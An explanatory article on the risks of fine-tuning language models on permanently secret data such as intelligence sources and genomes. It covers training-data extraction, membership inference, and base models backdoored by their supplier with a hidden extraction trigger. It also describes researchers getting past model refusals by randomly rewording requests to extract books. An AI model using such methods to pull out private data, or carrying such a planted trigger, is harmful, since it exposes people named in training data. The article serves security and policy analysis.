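# Training AI models on permanently secret information: what leaks through their outputs

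## What permanent secrecy asks of a trained model

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing. An organisation can then adapt a trained model, called the base model, to its own specialised work by training it further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Law firms, hospitals and ministries have reasons to fine-tune on confidential files, even though a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. For most files, that risk matters only until the contents are no longer sensitive, but the name of an intelligence source, the design of a nuclear weapon and a person's genome stay sensitive permanently. In 2026, the United States government faced the question of whether anyone can fine-tune a model on such information and rely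 on the model never to reveal it.

On 17 March of that year MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defense official, reported that the Defense Department was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified work. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see any of it, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder. Trials on unclassified data would come first.

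Language models already ran on classified networks, but they could only read secret documents, not train on them. In retrieval, software looks up a report when a user asks a question and places its text in the prompt. The model answers, but its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) don't change, so nothing of the report remains once the operator wipes the session. Training on the report changes the weights. The report's influence then goes wherever the weights go and reaches every user of the model, and the model contains no file that an administrator could find and delete.

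Training a model on an organisation's whole archive is attractive because the model could then use the organisation's language fluently and find connections between files, as *These startups are racing to make AI safe* explains (German, 2026). Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told German that this creates a Catch-22, because a model trained on enough material to do its job has also learned too much.

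Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank, told MIT Technology Review that he worried most about leaks within the government. Departments with different clearances might share one model, and a model trained on intelligence from human sources could then give an operative's name to a department with no right to it. He thought outside leaks were easier to prevent, since a well-built system would carry very little risk of the data reaching the internet or the AI company. Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave German a similar example, in which an analyst who covers Iraq can suddenly ask for the real names of sources in Asia. Raymond runs a company that sells retrieval software, so he gains from this worry, though Mehta's argument does not depend on him. Mehta's ranking is reasonable for a model that stays on an isolated network, but it does not cover a stolen copy of the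 weights.

It is unclear what has happened to the plan since March. On 30 March ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the federal classification system, issued guidance on using classified information with AI and acknowledged in its opening lines that adoption often outpaces the rules. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their models on its classified networks, up to the most restricted level. The officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) discussed deployment and operational use but did not mention training. The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined the department's general platform in August are certified only for controlled unclassified information, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

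The closest thing to public evidence of training on classified material came from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that required OpenAI to provide the department with "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models designed for national security. The same heading appears in the February 2026 update covering classified networks, but the government redacted everything under it. "Refinement" may well mean fine-tuning, perhaps on classified data, but an outsider cannot tell, and a government lawyer later said the earlier document was not the final version. An intelligence bill in the U.S. Congress has a section on harmonizing policies for training or refining AI models with classified data, which suggests that the agencies do not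 yet share a policy, but neither the bill nor the contract documents confirm that such training has begun.

However, there is clear pressure to begin. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) gave officials who refuse a data request from its central AI office seven days to justify the refusal.

### Secrets with no release date

A permanent secret is information whose disclosure would do harm at any future date, so nobody can set a release date for it. Most secrets stop being sensitive at some point. The choice of beaches for D-Day was a vital secret on 5 June 1944, but the German army could see the landings the next morning. A takeover bid is secret until it is announced, and an exam paper until the exam. Even a very old secret may eventually become safe to release. In 2011 the CIA released six documents on secret writing from 1917 and 1918, explaining that technology had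 advanced since then.

American law comes closest to permanent secrecy with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. These data are secret from the moment they exist, without any official decision, and are never declassified automatically. They leave the category only when the government judges that publishing them would pose no undue risk. It has made that judgment many times, so "permanent" here means only that the data are never presumed safe to release, however old they are.

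Other national security information falls under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order forbids keeping any information classified indefinitely, and historically valuable records are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies. Most exemptions end at 50 years. The two that continue by default cover key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and information that would reveal the identity of a human intelligence source. These last until 75 years, after which an agency can still ask an interagency panel to extend secrecy for specific information.

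There are good reasons for permanent secrecy. A source's children may still live in the country the source betrayed. People deciding today whether to inform for an intelligence service have a stake in how long it protects its past informants.

A genome is permanent regardless of any statute, because a person cannot change it like a password. People also share DNA with their relatives, half with a parent or child and about an eighth with a first cousin. In 2018, investigators in California identified the Golden State Killer, who had committed a series of murders in the 1970s and 1980s, by uploading crime-scene DNA to a public genealogy site and finding his distant cousins there, although he had never uploaded his own. Disclosing one person's genome also exposes relatives who never agreed to it, including some not yet born.

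### What fine-tuning does to a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In fine-tuning, a program goes through the new documents, checks the probability P that the model gave each actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. This lowers the sum of −log P over all the tokens. The program usually goes through the documents several times.

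Suppose a source's name takes up three tokens. After the words that introduce the name in a report, the base model might give those tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so it would produce the name one time in a million. If fine-tuning raises the probabilities to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the model produces the name about two times in five. These figures are invented, but fine-tuning is designed to raise the probabilities in this way.

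The training procedure does not distinguish the name from the rest of the report. The people who commission the training may want the model to learn only the house style and regional vocabulary, but the procedure rewards better prediction of the name as well. If anything, the name has a larger effect on the weights than common words do, because corrections are larger where the model assigned a low probability, as it does to an unfamiliar name. The effect is not confined to the report's exact wording, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

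How much of this an attacker can exploit depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who can see only generated text types prompts and reads answers like an ordinary user. The operator can log the prompts, limit their number and filter the answers. Members of Mehta's department without the right clearance have this kind of access, as does anyone who obtains a colleague's login.

Some systems also show token probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each word next, and these help an attacker a great deal. A name with a probability of 2% may never appear in a short conversation, but an attacker who can see the probabilities can try 200 candidate names in the same sentence and look for the one with a far higher probability than the others.

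An attacker who has the weights can run the model indefinitely, without the operator's logs or filters, and can train it further to undo its refusals. Comparing it with the base model also shows what the fine-tuning changed. Some base models are public, and the May agreements include open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which, as TechSpot points out, outsiders can inspect and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security, which is plausible for finding flaws, but openness also lets a thief compare the stolen model with its base.

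### A standard without an end date

A defence for an ordinary secret has to last only until the secret expires. If a model trained on next month's patrol routes resists every attack for two months, a successful attack in the third month reveals only routes that are out of date. Because a permanent secret never expires, its defence has to hold indefinitely.

Nobody can take a disclosure back. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. A ministry whose model has leaked can switch the model off, but it cannot recall copied weights or answers saved in other people's logs.

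Attacks on models improve over time, and the improved attacks also work on old copies. Cryptographers call a similar danger "harvest now, decrypt later", where an eavesdropper records encrypted messages today and keeps them until a machine exists that can break the code. Weights stolen in 2026 will be exposed to the methods of 2046. So when testers attack a model and find no leak, their result covers only the attacks of that year. Only a mathematical guarantee like the one differential privacy offers could also cover future attacks.

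Sets of weights containing secrets would also accumulate. The Department of War wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. Fine-tuned weights do not carry over to a new base model, so a department that kept to this schedule would have to train each new model on its secrets and then guard or destroy the weights of each retired one. A dispute with a supplier can have the same effect. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports, citing a senior official, that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90% of its classified systems off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute. Under the old rule, those models could be used on classified data but not trained on it. If they had been trained on it, the parties would have had to agree during a lawsuit on who would erase the weights and who would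 verify that they were erased.

If the chance of a leak in any one year is p, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 1% gives about a 39.5% chance of a leak over 50 years, and about 53% over 75 years, the span of the longest standard exemption in the executive order. Keeping the 50-year risk down to 1% would require a yearly risk of about one in 5,000. For a permanent secret, no fixed yearly risk above zero is small enough, because the chance of a leak approaches 100% over time. That chance stays below 100% only if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough for the sum of all future risks to be finite. There is little reason to expect this for weights already in someone else's hands, because attacks are improving.

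The calculation assumes that the years are independent, which may not be true. The 1% may reflect doubt about whether the weights hold the secret in recoverable form. If they do not hold it this year, they will not hold it next year either, so the risk does not compound. But a ministry also faces the risk of a theft, a careless configuration or a new method of attack every year, and these risks do accumulate.

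Names of sources have also leaked from filing cabinets and through cleared employees, as a defender of the Pentagon's plan might point out, and the same formula applies to them. But an agency can burn a folder or move it to a better safe. If someone steals the folder, they get only that folder, and the agency can list what it held and warn the people named in it. It is much harder to establish what a given user or thief could have got out of a model.

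European privacy law sets a lower bar. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law. The board said the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about the people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be "insignificant". Regulators are to judge this by the means someone is reasonably likely to use, considering cost, time and available technology.

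This test is sensible for a customer's postal address but too weak for a source's name, for at least two reasons. A hostile intelligence service may spend years and large sums on finding a single name, so the means "reasonably likely" to be used include many that would be absurd in other cases. The board also didn't specify a period for "very unlikely". Many people would describe a 1% chance a year that way, but over fifty years it becomes the 39.5% above. EU data protection law also mostly excludes the dead, although a source's family and the descendants who inherit a person's genome live on.

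### Five thousand field reports

Suppose that a foreign ministry fine-tunes a model on 5,000 reports from its officers abroad, so that staff at home can draft and ask questions in the ministry's own idiom. The reports hold four permanent secrets:

- (a) The name of a source, written out in full in a few of the reports.
- (b) The fact that a certain site was ever the subject of a report. The report on it may be dull, but its existence would tell the site's owners that somebody was watching.
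- (c) The source's workplace. No report names it, but one mentions the shift pattern, another the view from the canteen, a third the promotion of a colleague.
- (d) A collection programme, meaning a coordinated effort to gather one kind of information. No single report gives it away. It shows only in the dates, places and subjects of several hundred reports side by side.

A careful clerk could find the name with a text search and black it out before training. Hiding the site would require removing the whole report, because blacking out a phrase would not be enough. A search would not find the workplace, because the word does not appear. The programme would still be in the training data even if each of the 5,000 reports passed an honest review.

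## Extracting the training text

Only one of the ministry's four secrets, the source's name, is written out in the reports, so an attacker could get it by making the model repeat its training data. How hard that is depends on how often the name occurs, how the ministry trained the model, and where the base model came from.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a passage of its training data if it assigns that passage a higher probability than general knowledge of the language and subject would explain. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorized passage in its output. A model may have memorized text that nobody has found a way to extract.

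*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test, which uses 100 tokens of training text. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix). In verbatim extraction, every token has to match. Near-verbatim extraction allows small differences. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) choose a measure of distance between passages and accept any output within a set distance of the original. This suits novels better than secrets. A report with ten words changed still exposes the source if his name is intact, but an otherwise perfect copy may not if it gets his surname wrong.

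The result also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Most chat products instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a name's first token has a probability of 30% and another token has 35%, greedy decoding will never produce the name, but a user who repeats the question will soon see it. Jamie Hayes and colleagues warned in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) that developers who test with greedy decoding may publish figures quite different from what users can extract.

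Their alternative is probabilistic extraction. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n independent attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, which means n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If a name comes out once in a thousand attempts (q = 0.001), an attacker who wants a 90% chance of seeing it needs n = ln 0.1 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,301.4, or 2,302 attempts. With a limit of 100 questions a day, that would take a little over three weeks, which is too short a delay to protect a secret that has to last for decades. The formula is the same as the one for yearly risks, with attempts in place of years. It is safer to assume independence for attempts than for years, because every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt.

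An attacker who sees only text still has to recognise the name, which will appear two or three times in those 2,302 answers, perhaps among hundreds of other names. Repetition helps somewhat, and a counterintelligence service could check the names against the staff list of a place it already suspects. An attacker who sees token probabilities can multiply them to get q without sampling. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, also uses this probability, because drawing n samples for every record would take a very large amount of computation.

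*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which look for any personal detail the model has memorized, from targeted attacks, which look for a particular person's details. Targeted attacks are harder because the model has to connect the right detail with the right person. That difficulty gives the ministry little protection, because any source's name would be useful to a hostile intelligence service.

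### Telling memory from guesswork

A model can also reproduce training text it hasn't memorized, because the text is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues measured this with OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. They gave the 32-billion-parameter version the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens. It correctly completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages outside that data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses.

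Names and dates are usually shorter than ten tokens, so a model is even more likely to get them right by guessing. To account for this, the ministry could replace the source's name in the sentence with each of 999 other names of the same kind, and compare their probabilities with that of the real name. If the model has not memorized the real name and the other names are comparable, the real one has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If it doesn't rank first, the ministry has learned little, because another prompt might reveal it.

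Long passages pose the opposite problem. Testing Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token continuation could count as memorized at probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, far too low for anyone to ever sample it. They therefore call text extractable only if the evidence shows that the model memorized it and the model will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. This rule is sensible for copyright cases but weaker for permanent secrets, because what counts as realistic depends on today's prompts and computing costs, and a thief with the weights can check candidate names without sampling at all.

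### Books from commercial models

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that unique strings such as credit card numbers could be recovered from language models trained on text that contained them. Two years later Carlini and a larger team sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used membership tests to pick out probable training data. They recovered hundreds of verbatim passages, including rare and sensitive ones, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, although OpenAI had trained it to be a conversational assistant. A simple, repetitive prompt was enough, and the longest passage was more than 4,000 characters long.

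Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, went after whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tried to recover thirteen of them from four commercial models. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers resubmitted the request with random changes to its wording until one version got through. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

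| Model | Share of the book recovered | Altered requests before the model complied | Cost of the continuation | Longest stretch (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Extraction also worked unusually well on Harry Potter. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced four books almost whole. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and extracted nothing. The models date from the first half of 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures do not carry over to current products.

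GPT-4.1's 4% reflects its refusals more than how much it had memorized. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more of the text when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and repeated refused requests after a pause.

### A secret that occurs once

A defender of the ministry's plan could fairly object that Harry Potter is a poor stand-in for a secret, because copies of the novel and quotations from it are all over the web, whereas a source's name may occur in three reports. Carlini and colleagues had found by 2023 that memorization increases with the number of times a text is repeated in the training data and with the size of the model.

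More recent work gives the objection some support. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. Without a prompt, the models usually reproduced about as much training text as when prompted with the beginnings of training documents, but most of it was duplicated material such as software licences, code and templates.

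Ordinary use carries less risk. When Barmina and colleagues prompted the models with everyday sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 when they used the beginnings of real training documents. So an analyst who asks innocent questions is unlikely to be shown a passage that occurs only once in the training text.

However, even a low success rate can expose many reports across a whole archive. If one attempt in a hundred worked (an invented figure), an attacker who knew how each of the ministry's 5,000 reports began, and tried each one once, would get text from about 50 of them. These openings may not be hard to guess, since official reports tend to start with the same headings. It is also doubtful whether results from general training apply to fine-tuning, where the program goes through a small set of documents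 several times with nothing else in between.

### Medical and legal conversations

Furukawa and Oprea directly tested fine-tuning on a small private dataset. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, with their replies, and invented a person behind each question, with a name, city, email address and date of birth. A language model then extended each exchange into a longer conversation in which the assistant used these details, such as to draft an email to the person's doctor. Because the details were synthetic, the base model could not have learned them before fine-tuning. Each invented person appeared in fewer than three conversations on average, and no detail occurred ten times or more.

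They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and used the version saved after the fifth pass over the data. Their attacker could send prompts and see token probabilities, but had no access to the weights or the base model. The attack targeted one detail about one person and produced a ranked list of guesses.

Common answers are a problem for such an attack, because a model gives a large city a high probability for anyone. Furukawa and Oprea's method therefore scores each candidate city or date twice, once after a prompt about the person and once after a prompt about nobody in particular, and subtracts:

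score = ln P(candidate | prompt about the person) − ln P(candidate | general prompt)

In an invented example, the model gives Chicago a probability of 6% with the prompt about the person and 5% with the general prompt, and gives Gainesville 1% and 0.01%. Chicago is more likely, but its score is only 0.18, while Gainesville's is 4.6, so Gainesville moves to the top. The method skips this step for email addresses, which depend too much on the person's name for a general prompt to be useful.

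To see how much fine-tuning had added, the researchers ran the same attack on the base model. They also left out New York and Los Angeles, which the base model guessed for nearly everyone. They repeated the attack at six levels of knowledge. The attacker always had the person's name, and in five of the six cases something more. The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 guesses in the medical data:

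| What the attacker knew besides the name | City, base model | City, fine-tuned | Email, fine-tuned | Date of birth, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.08% | 15.74% | 15.85% | 0.19% |
| Age, sex and similar attributes | 12.39% | 20.85% | 21.10% | 1.46% |
| A few keywords about the complaint | 12.22% | 19.79% | 21.02% | 0.35% |
| A short summary of the complaint | 12.06% | 20.00% | 20.73% | 0.44% |
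| The subject area and format of the data | 7.58% | 22.30% | 21.10% | 0.19% |
| The training record with personal details removed | 8.03% | 22.63% | 20.78% | 2.56% |

When the attacker knew only a name, most of the correct cities were guesswork, since fine-tuning added fewer than five percentage points to the base model's success rate. For email addresses, fine-tuning added about eight points, doubling the base model's 7.88%. Dates of birth hardly leaked. Picking 50 dates at random from a 70-year span would include the right one about 0.2% of the time. Even an attacker who knew the person's age succeeded only 1.46% of the time, which is worse than picking 50 random days from the right year.

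The row for subject area and format is more worrying. That attacker knew only the person's name and what a typical record in the dataset looked like, but found the city almost as often as an attacker who had the person's own record with the details removed. Anyone who has worked at the ministry has the same kind of knowledge about its reports.

Fifty guesses is a generous allowance for finding an email address, but a security service looking for a spy would find it very useful to narrow its search to 50 people.

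Larger models leaked more. When the attack used five guesses and a summary of the complaint, fine-tuning raised its success rate for email addresses by 4.78 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.84 points in a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. It did not raise the rate in a 3-billion-parameter model. Size is not the only factor, since DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model leaked much less than Qwen's. The attack also does not require an open model. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its commercial interface, which returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Using just a name, the attack found 13.18% of email addresses, compared with 5.45% before fine-tuning.

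These results weaken the objection about repetition but don't refute it. Some details leaked after appearing only a handful of times, and in this range the researchers found no consistent link between the number of copies and the attack's success. But most details did not leak, even when the attacker had the redacted record and 50 guesses. A ministry might well keep a single source secret, but it should expect some to be exposed if it has 200.

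### A tampered base model

The attacks so far assume that the base model's supplier has not tampered with it. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines a supplier that prepares the model for extraction. Before release, the supplier trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a question from its training data that begins with a given word. At first this brings out only the supplier's own examples, but after a customer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers, the same instruction brings out the customer's questions. The supplier only needs to be able to send prompts to the fine-tuned model, without access to its weights or token probabilities.

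The researchers tested this on four open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, using sets of 5,000 private examples. In the best realistic case, where the supplier had to guess the opening words from public datasets, the attack recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. When the supplier knew every opening word and how many questions began with it, the figure for the largest model rose to 94.9%. That took about a million samples, which an operator who keeps logs ought to notice. The tampering did not lower the models' scores on general tests, so a customer would have had no reason to suspect it.

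A fine-tuning example usually consists of a prompt and an answer, and training software can adjust the model's weights to predict both or only the answer. The attack works because several popular open-source tools predict both by default, so the model also memorizes the prompts, which nobody needs it to write. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the prompts from the calculation, the average overlap between an output and the nearest real question fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, and extraction became infeasible. The test questions came from public datasets, so the base models might have seen some of them before, but if that explained the leak, the questions should have kept coming out after this change.

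Leaving prompts out of the loss calculation is easy, and any ministry should do it when it trains on questions and answers. However, it protects only the information in the prompts. Furukawa and Oprea deliberately put personal details in the assistant's answers, because models are normally trained on those. If the ministry trains on the reports themselves as plain text, this method offers no protection because there are no prompts.

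The other defences did worse. A customer can check for tampering by asking the model for training data in various ways. This gives some warning if the supplier's secret instruction is an ordinary sentence, but if the instruction is gibberish, the model behaves normally. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests somewhat increased refusals in one model, but the attacker could discard those and sample again. Adding noise during training stopped the extraction but reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by at least two thirds. More passes over the private data strengthened the attack, though the gains levelled off after seven or eight. Training only an adapter (a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model) made little difference.

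Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Flourish*, tampered with base models differently. Their attacker knows the beginnings of some private texts and trains the base model to give low probabilities to false continuations. When the victim later fine-tunes the model on the real texts, it fits them more closely than it otherwise would, and the attacker can extract more. The attacker must know more in advance than with Zhang's method, though standard report headings might supply part of that knowledge.

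On an isolated government network, an outside supplier cannot send prompts to the finished model. Under the Pentagon's reported plan, company staff would need a clearance to see the training data, but a hidden instruction would let anyone who could use the model and knew the wording get around that rule. A thief who had the weights could also use it.

### Cleaning the data first

A model cannot memorize a name that never enters its training data. Scrubbing removes names and similar details before training, usually with software that replaces them with labels such as "person". Furukawa and Oprea tried this with Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool. It masked every email address and practically every personal name, but missed about 38% of locations. Only 13% of what it masked as dates were dates; the rest included many other numbers, such as doses of medicine.

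The model also became less useful. On tasks that required personal details, such as editing a letter the user supplied, it sometimes wrote the labels in place of the details. Only 64.3% of its medical answers and 84.8% of its legal answers contained no labels, compared with 100% before scrubbing. Furukawa and Oprea did not report attacks on the scrubbed models, so their figures show how much the tool masked but not how much an attacker could still recover.

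The tool found 100% of names, rounded to the nearest percentage point, so it could still have missed up to one in 200. That is excellent for a hospital that wants to reduce its exposure. But in an archive that mentions people 20,000 times, that rate could leave up to 100 mentions in place, and one is enough to put a source's name in the training data. Software that looks for names will also miss descriptions that identify someone without naming them, such as "the colonel's brother-in-law". The ministry would need people to check the reports after the software, and they would have to see the list of sources to know which names matter.

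Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is easier to automate. Memorization increases with repetition, so deduplication should help with passages that occur dozens of times, but it would do little to protect the source. His name occurs in only a few reports, and at such low counts, having fewer copies made no consistent difference in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment. The reports were also written on different days about different meetings, so a program that deletes duplicates would keep them all.

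## Detecting that a record was in the training set

The ministry's second secret is that one of its reports concerns a certain site. An attacker can learn this even if the model never repeats any of the report's text. A model usually predicts the texts it trained on slightly better than similar texts it has not seen, and the attacker can use that difference to infer that the report was in the training data. Deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set is called membership inference.

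### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the task as a game between a trainer and an attacker:

1. The trainer draws a training set at random from a large pool of records and trains a model on it.
2. The trainer tosses a coin. On heads, the trainer picks a record from the training set. On tails, the trainer picks a fresh record from the same pool.
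3. The attacker receives the record, may query the model and look at other records from the pool, and guesses how the coin landed.

An attacker who ignores the model guesses correctly half the time, because records in the training set and records outside it come from the same pool and look alike. Any accuracy above 50% comes from the model.

Showing that a record was in the training set is often harmless, as with an encyclopaedia article in a chatbot's training data. It reveals a secret when all the records have something sensitive in common. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who shows that a person's record was in its training data has shown that the person has cancer. A model trained on records from a clinic for an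 inherited disease would expose the clinic's patients in the same way, and to some extent their relatives.

The game gives the attacker the record, but the owners of the ministry's site do not have it. They could guess at the report's contents, and partial knowledge is sometimes enough. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients in a set of health records remained easy to detect even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. But they studied diagnostic models, and a language model's predictions depend much more on exact wording.

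The owners would do better to write the record themselves. They could show a distinctive memo to an employee they suspect and later test whether the ministry's model was trained on it. If an officer copied the memo into a report, the owners would have an exact copy of part of the training data.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average of −ln P over its tokens. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, so the attacker guesses that low-loss records were in the training set. But some records are easy for any model, including one that never trained on them. When Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a model that labels small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were in the training set. It was much better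 at recognising images outside the training set, which made up all of the 1% with the highest loss. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in most attacks that do not adjust for how difficult each record is.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, makes that adjustment by training other models for comparison:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the trainer's and draws many random training sets from it.
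2. The attacker trains a reference model on each set, adding the record in question to half of the sets and leaving it out of the others.
3. The attacker measures each reference model's loss on the record. One bell curve is fitted to the losses of the models that saw the record, and another to the losses of those that did not.
4. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the record and compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

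Λ = p(loss | record in the training set) / p(loss | record not in the training set)

5. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more members.

Suppose that the reference models have an average loss of 3.0 on the report if they saw it and 3.2 if they did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. If the ministry's model has a loss of 2.95, Λ is about 20, so this loss is 20 times as likely if the report was in the training set. A form letter, by contrast, might have a loss of 1.5 in every model, whether or not the model had seen it. The simple attack would be more confident about the letter than about the report, but the letter's Λ is close to 1. (These figures are invented.)

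If the two curves were exactly right, no other test based on the loss could catch more members at the same rate of false alarms. But the attack takes a lot of computation, since Carlini and colleagues trained up to 256 reference models for each dataset. They also tried a version that takes less computation and uses only models that have not seen the record, which the attacker can train before choosing a target. It measures how unusual the target model's result would be if the record were not in the training set. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

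### Rare false alarms and base rates

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC (the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate). The AUC equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

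The AUC can hide serious leaks because it is an average. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else with an attack that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first exposes one person in 1,000, while the second is practically useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

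Even a low false-positive rate has to be weighed against how likely membership was to begin with. Suppose that an attack flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If the attacker already thought that membership was as likely as not, a flag raises the probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%. If the attacker had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the result is very different:

(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

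A security service that tested 100,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, would get about 10 correct flags and 100 false ones. This would reduce 100,000 leads to about 110, but it would not prove that any particular document was in the training data.

Several records about the same site make detection easier for an attacker. If the attack flags two of them and its errors are independent, the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 91%.

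If the attack does not flag a record, that is only weak evidence that the record was not in the training set, because this attack misses 90% of members. A record with a 50% chance of being in the training set before the attack still has a 47% chance if it is not flagged. So the ministry would learn little if it attacked its own model and the attack did not flag the report.

### Why fine-tuned data are easier to detect

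LiRA takes a lot of compute to run against language models because the attacker has to train many of them. To test it, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using over 20 billion tokens of web text. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Under realistic conditions, with one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model.

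Repeated passes over the training data made detection easier. In a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Records used late in training also tended to be easier to detect than those used early. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning records are at greater risk of detection, because fine-tuning often repeats its data and comes after the general training.

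Dataset size also matters. With a single pass over the data, Hayes and colleagues found the highest AUC at about a million records, and lower AUCs for both smaller and larger datasets. But a small dataset takes little enough compute that a trainer can go through it several times.

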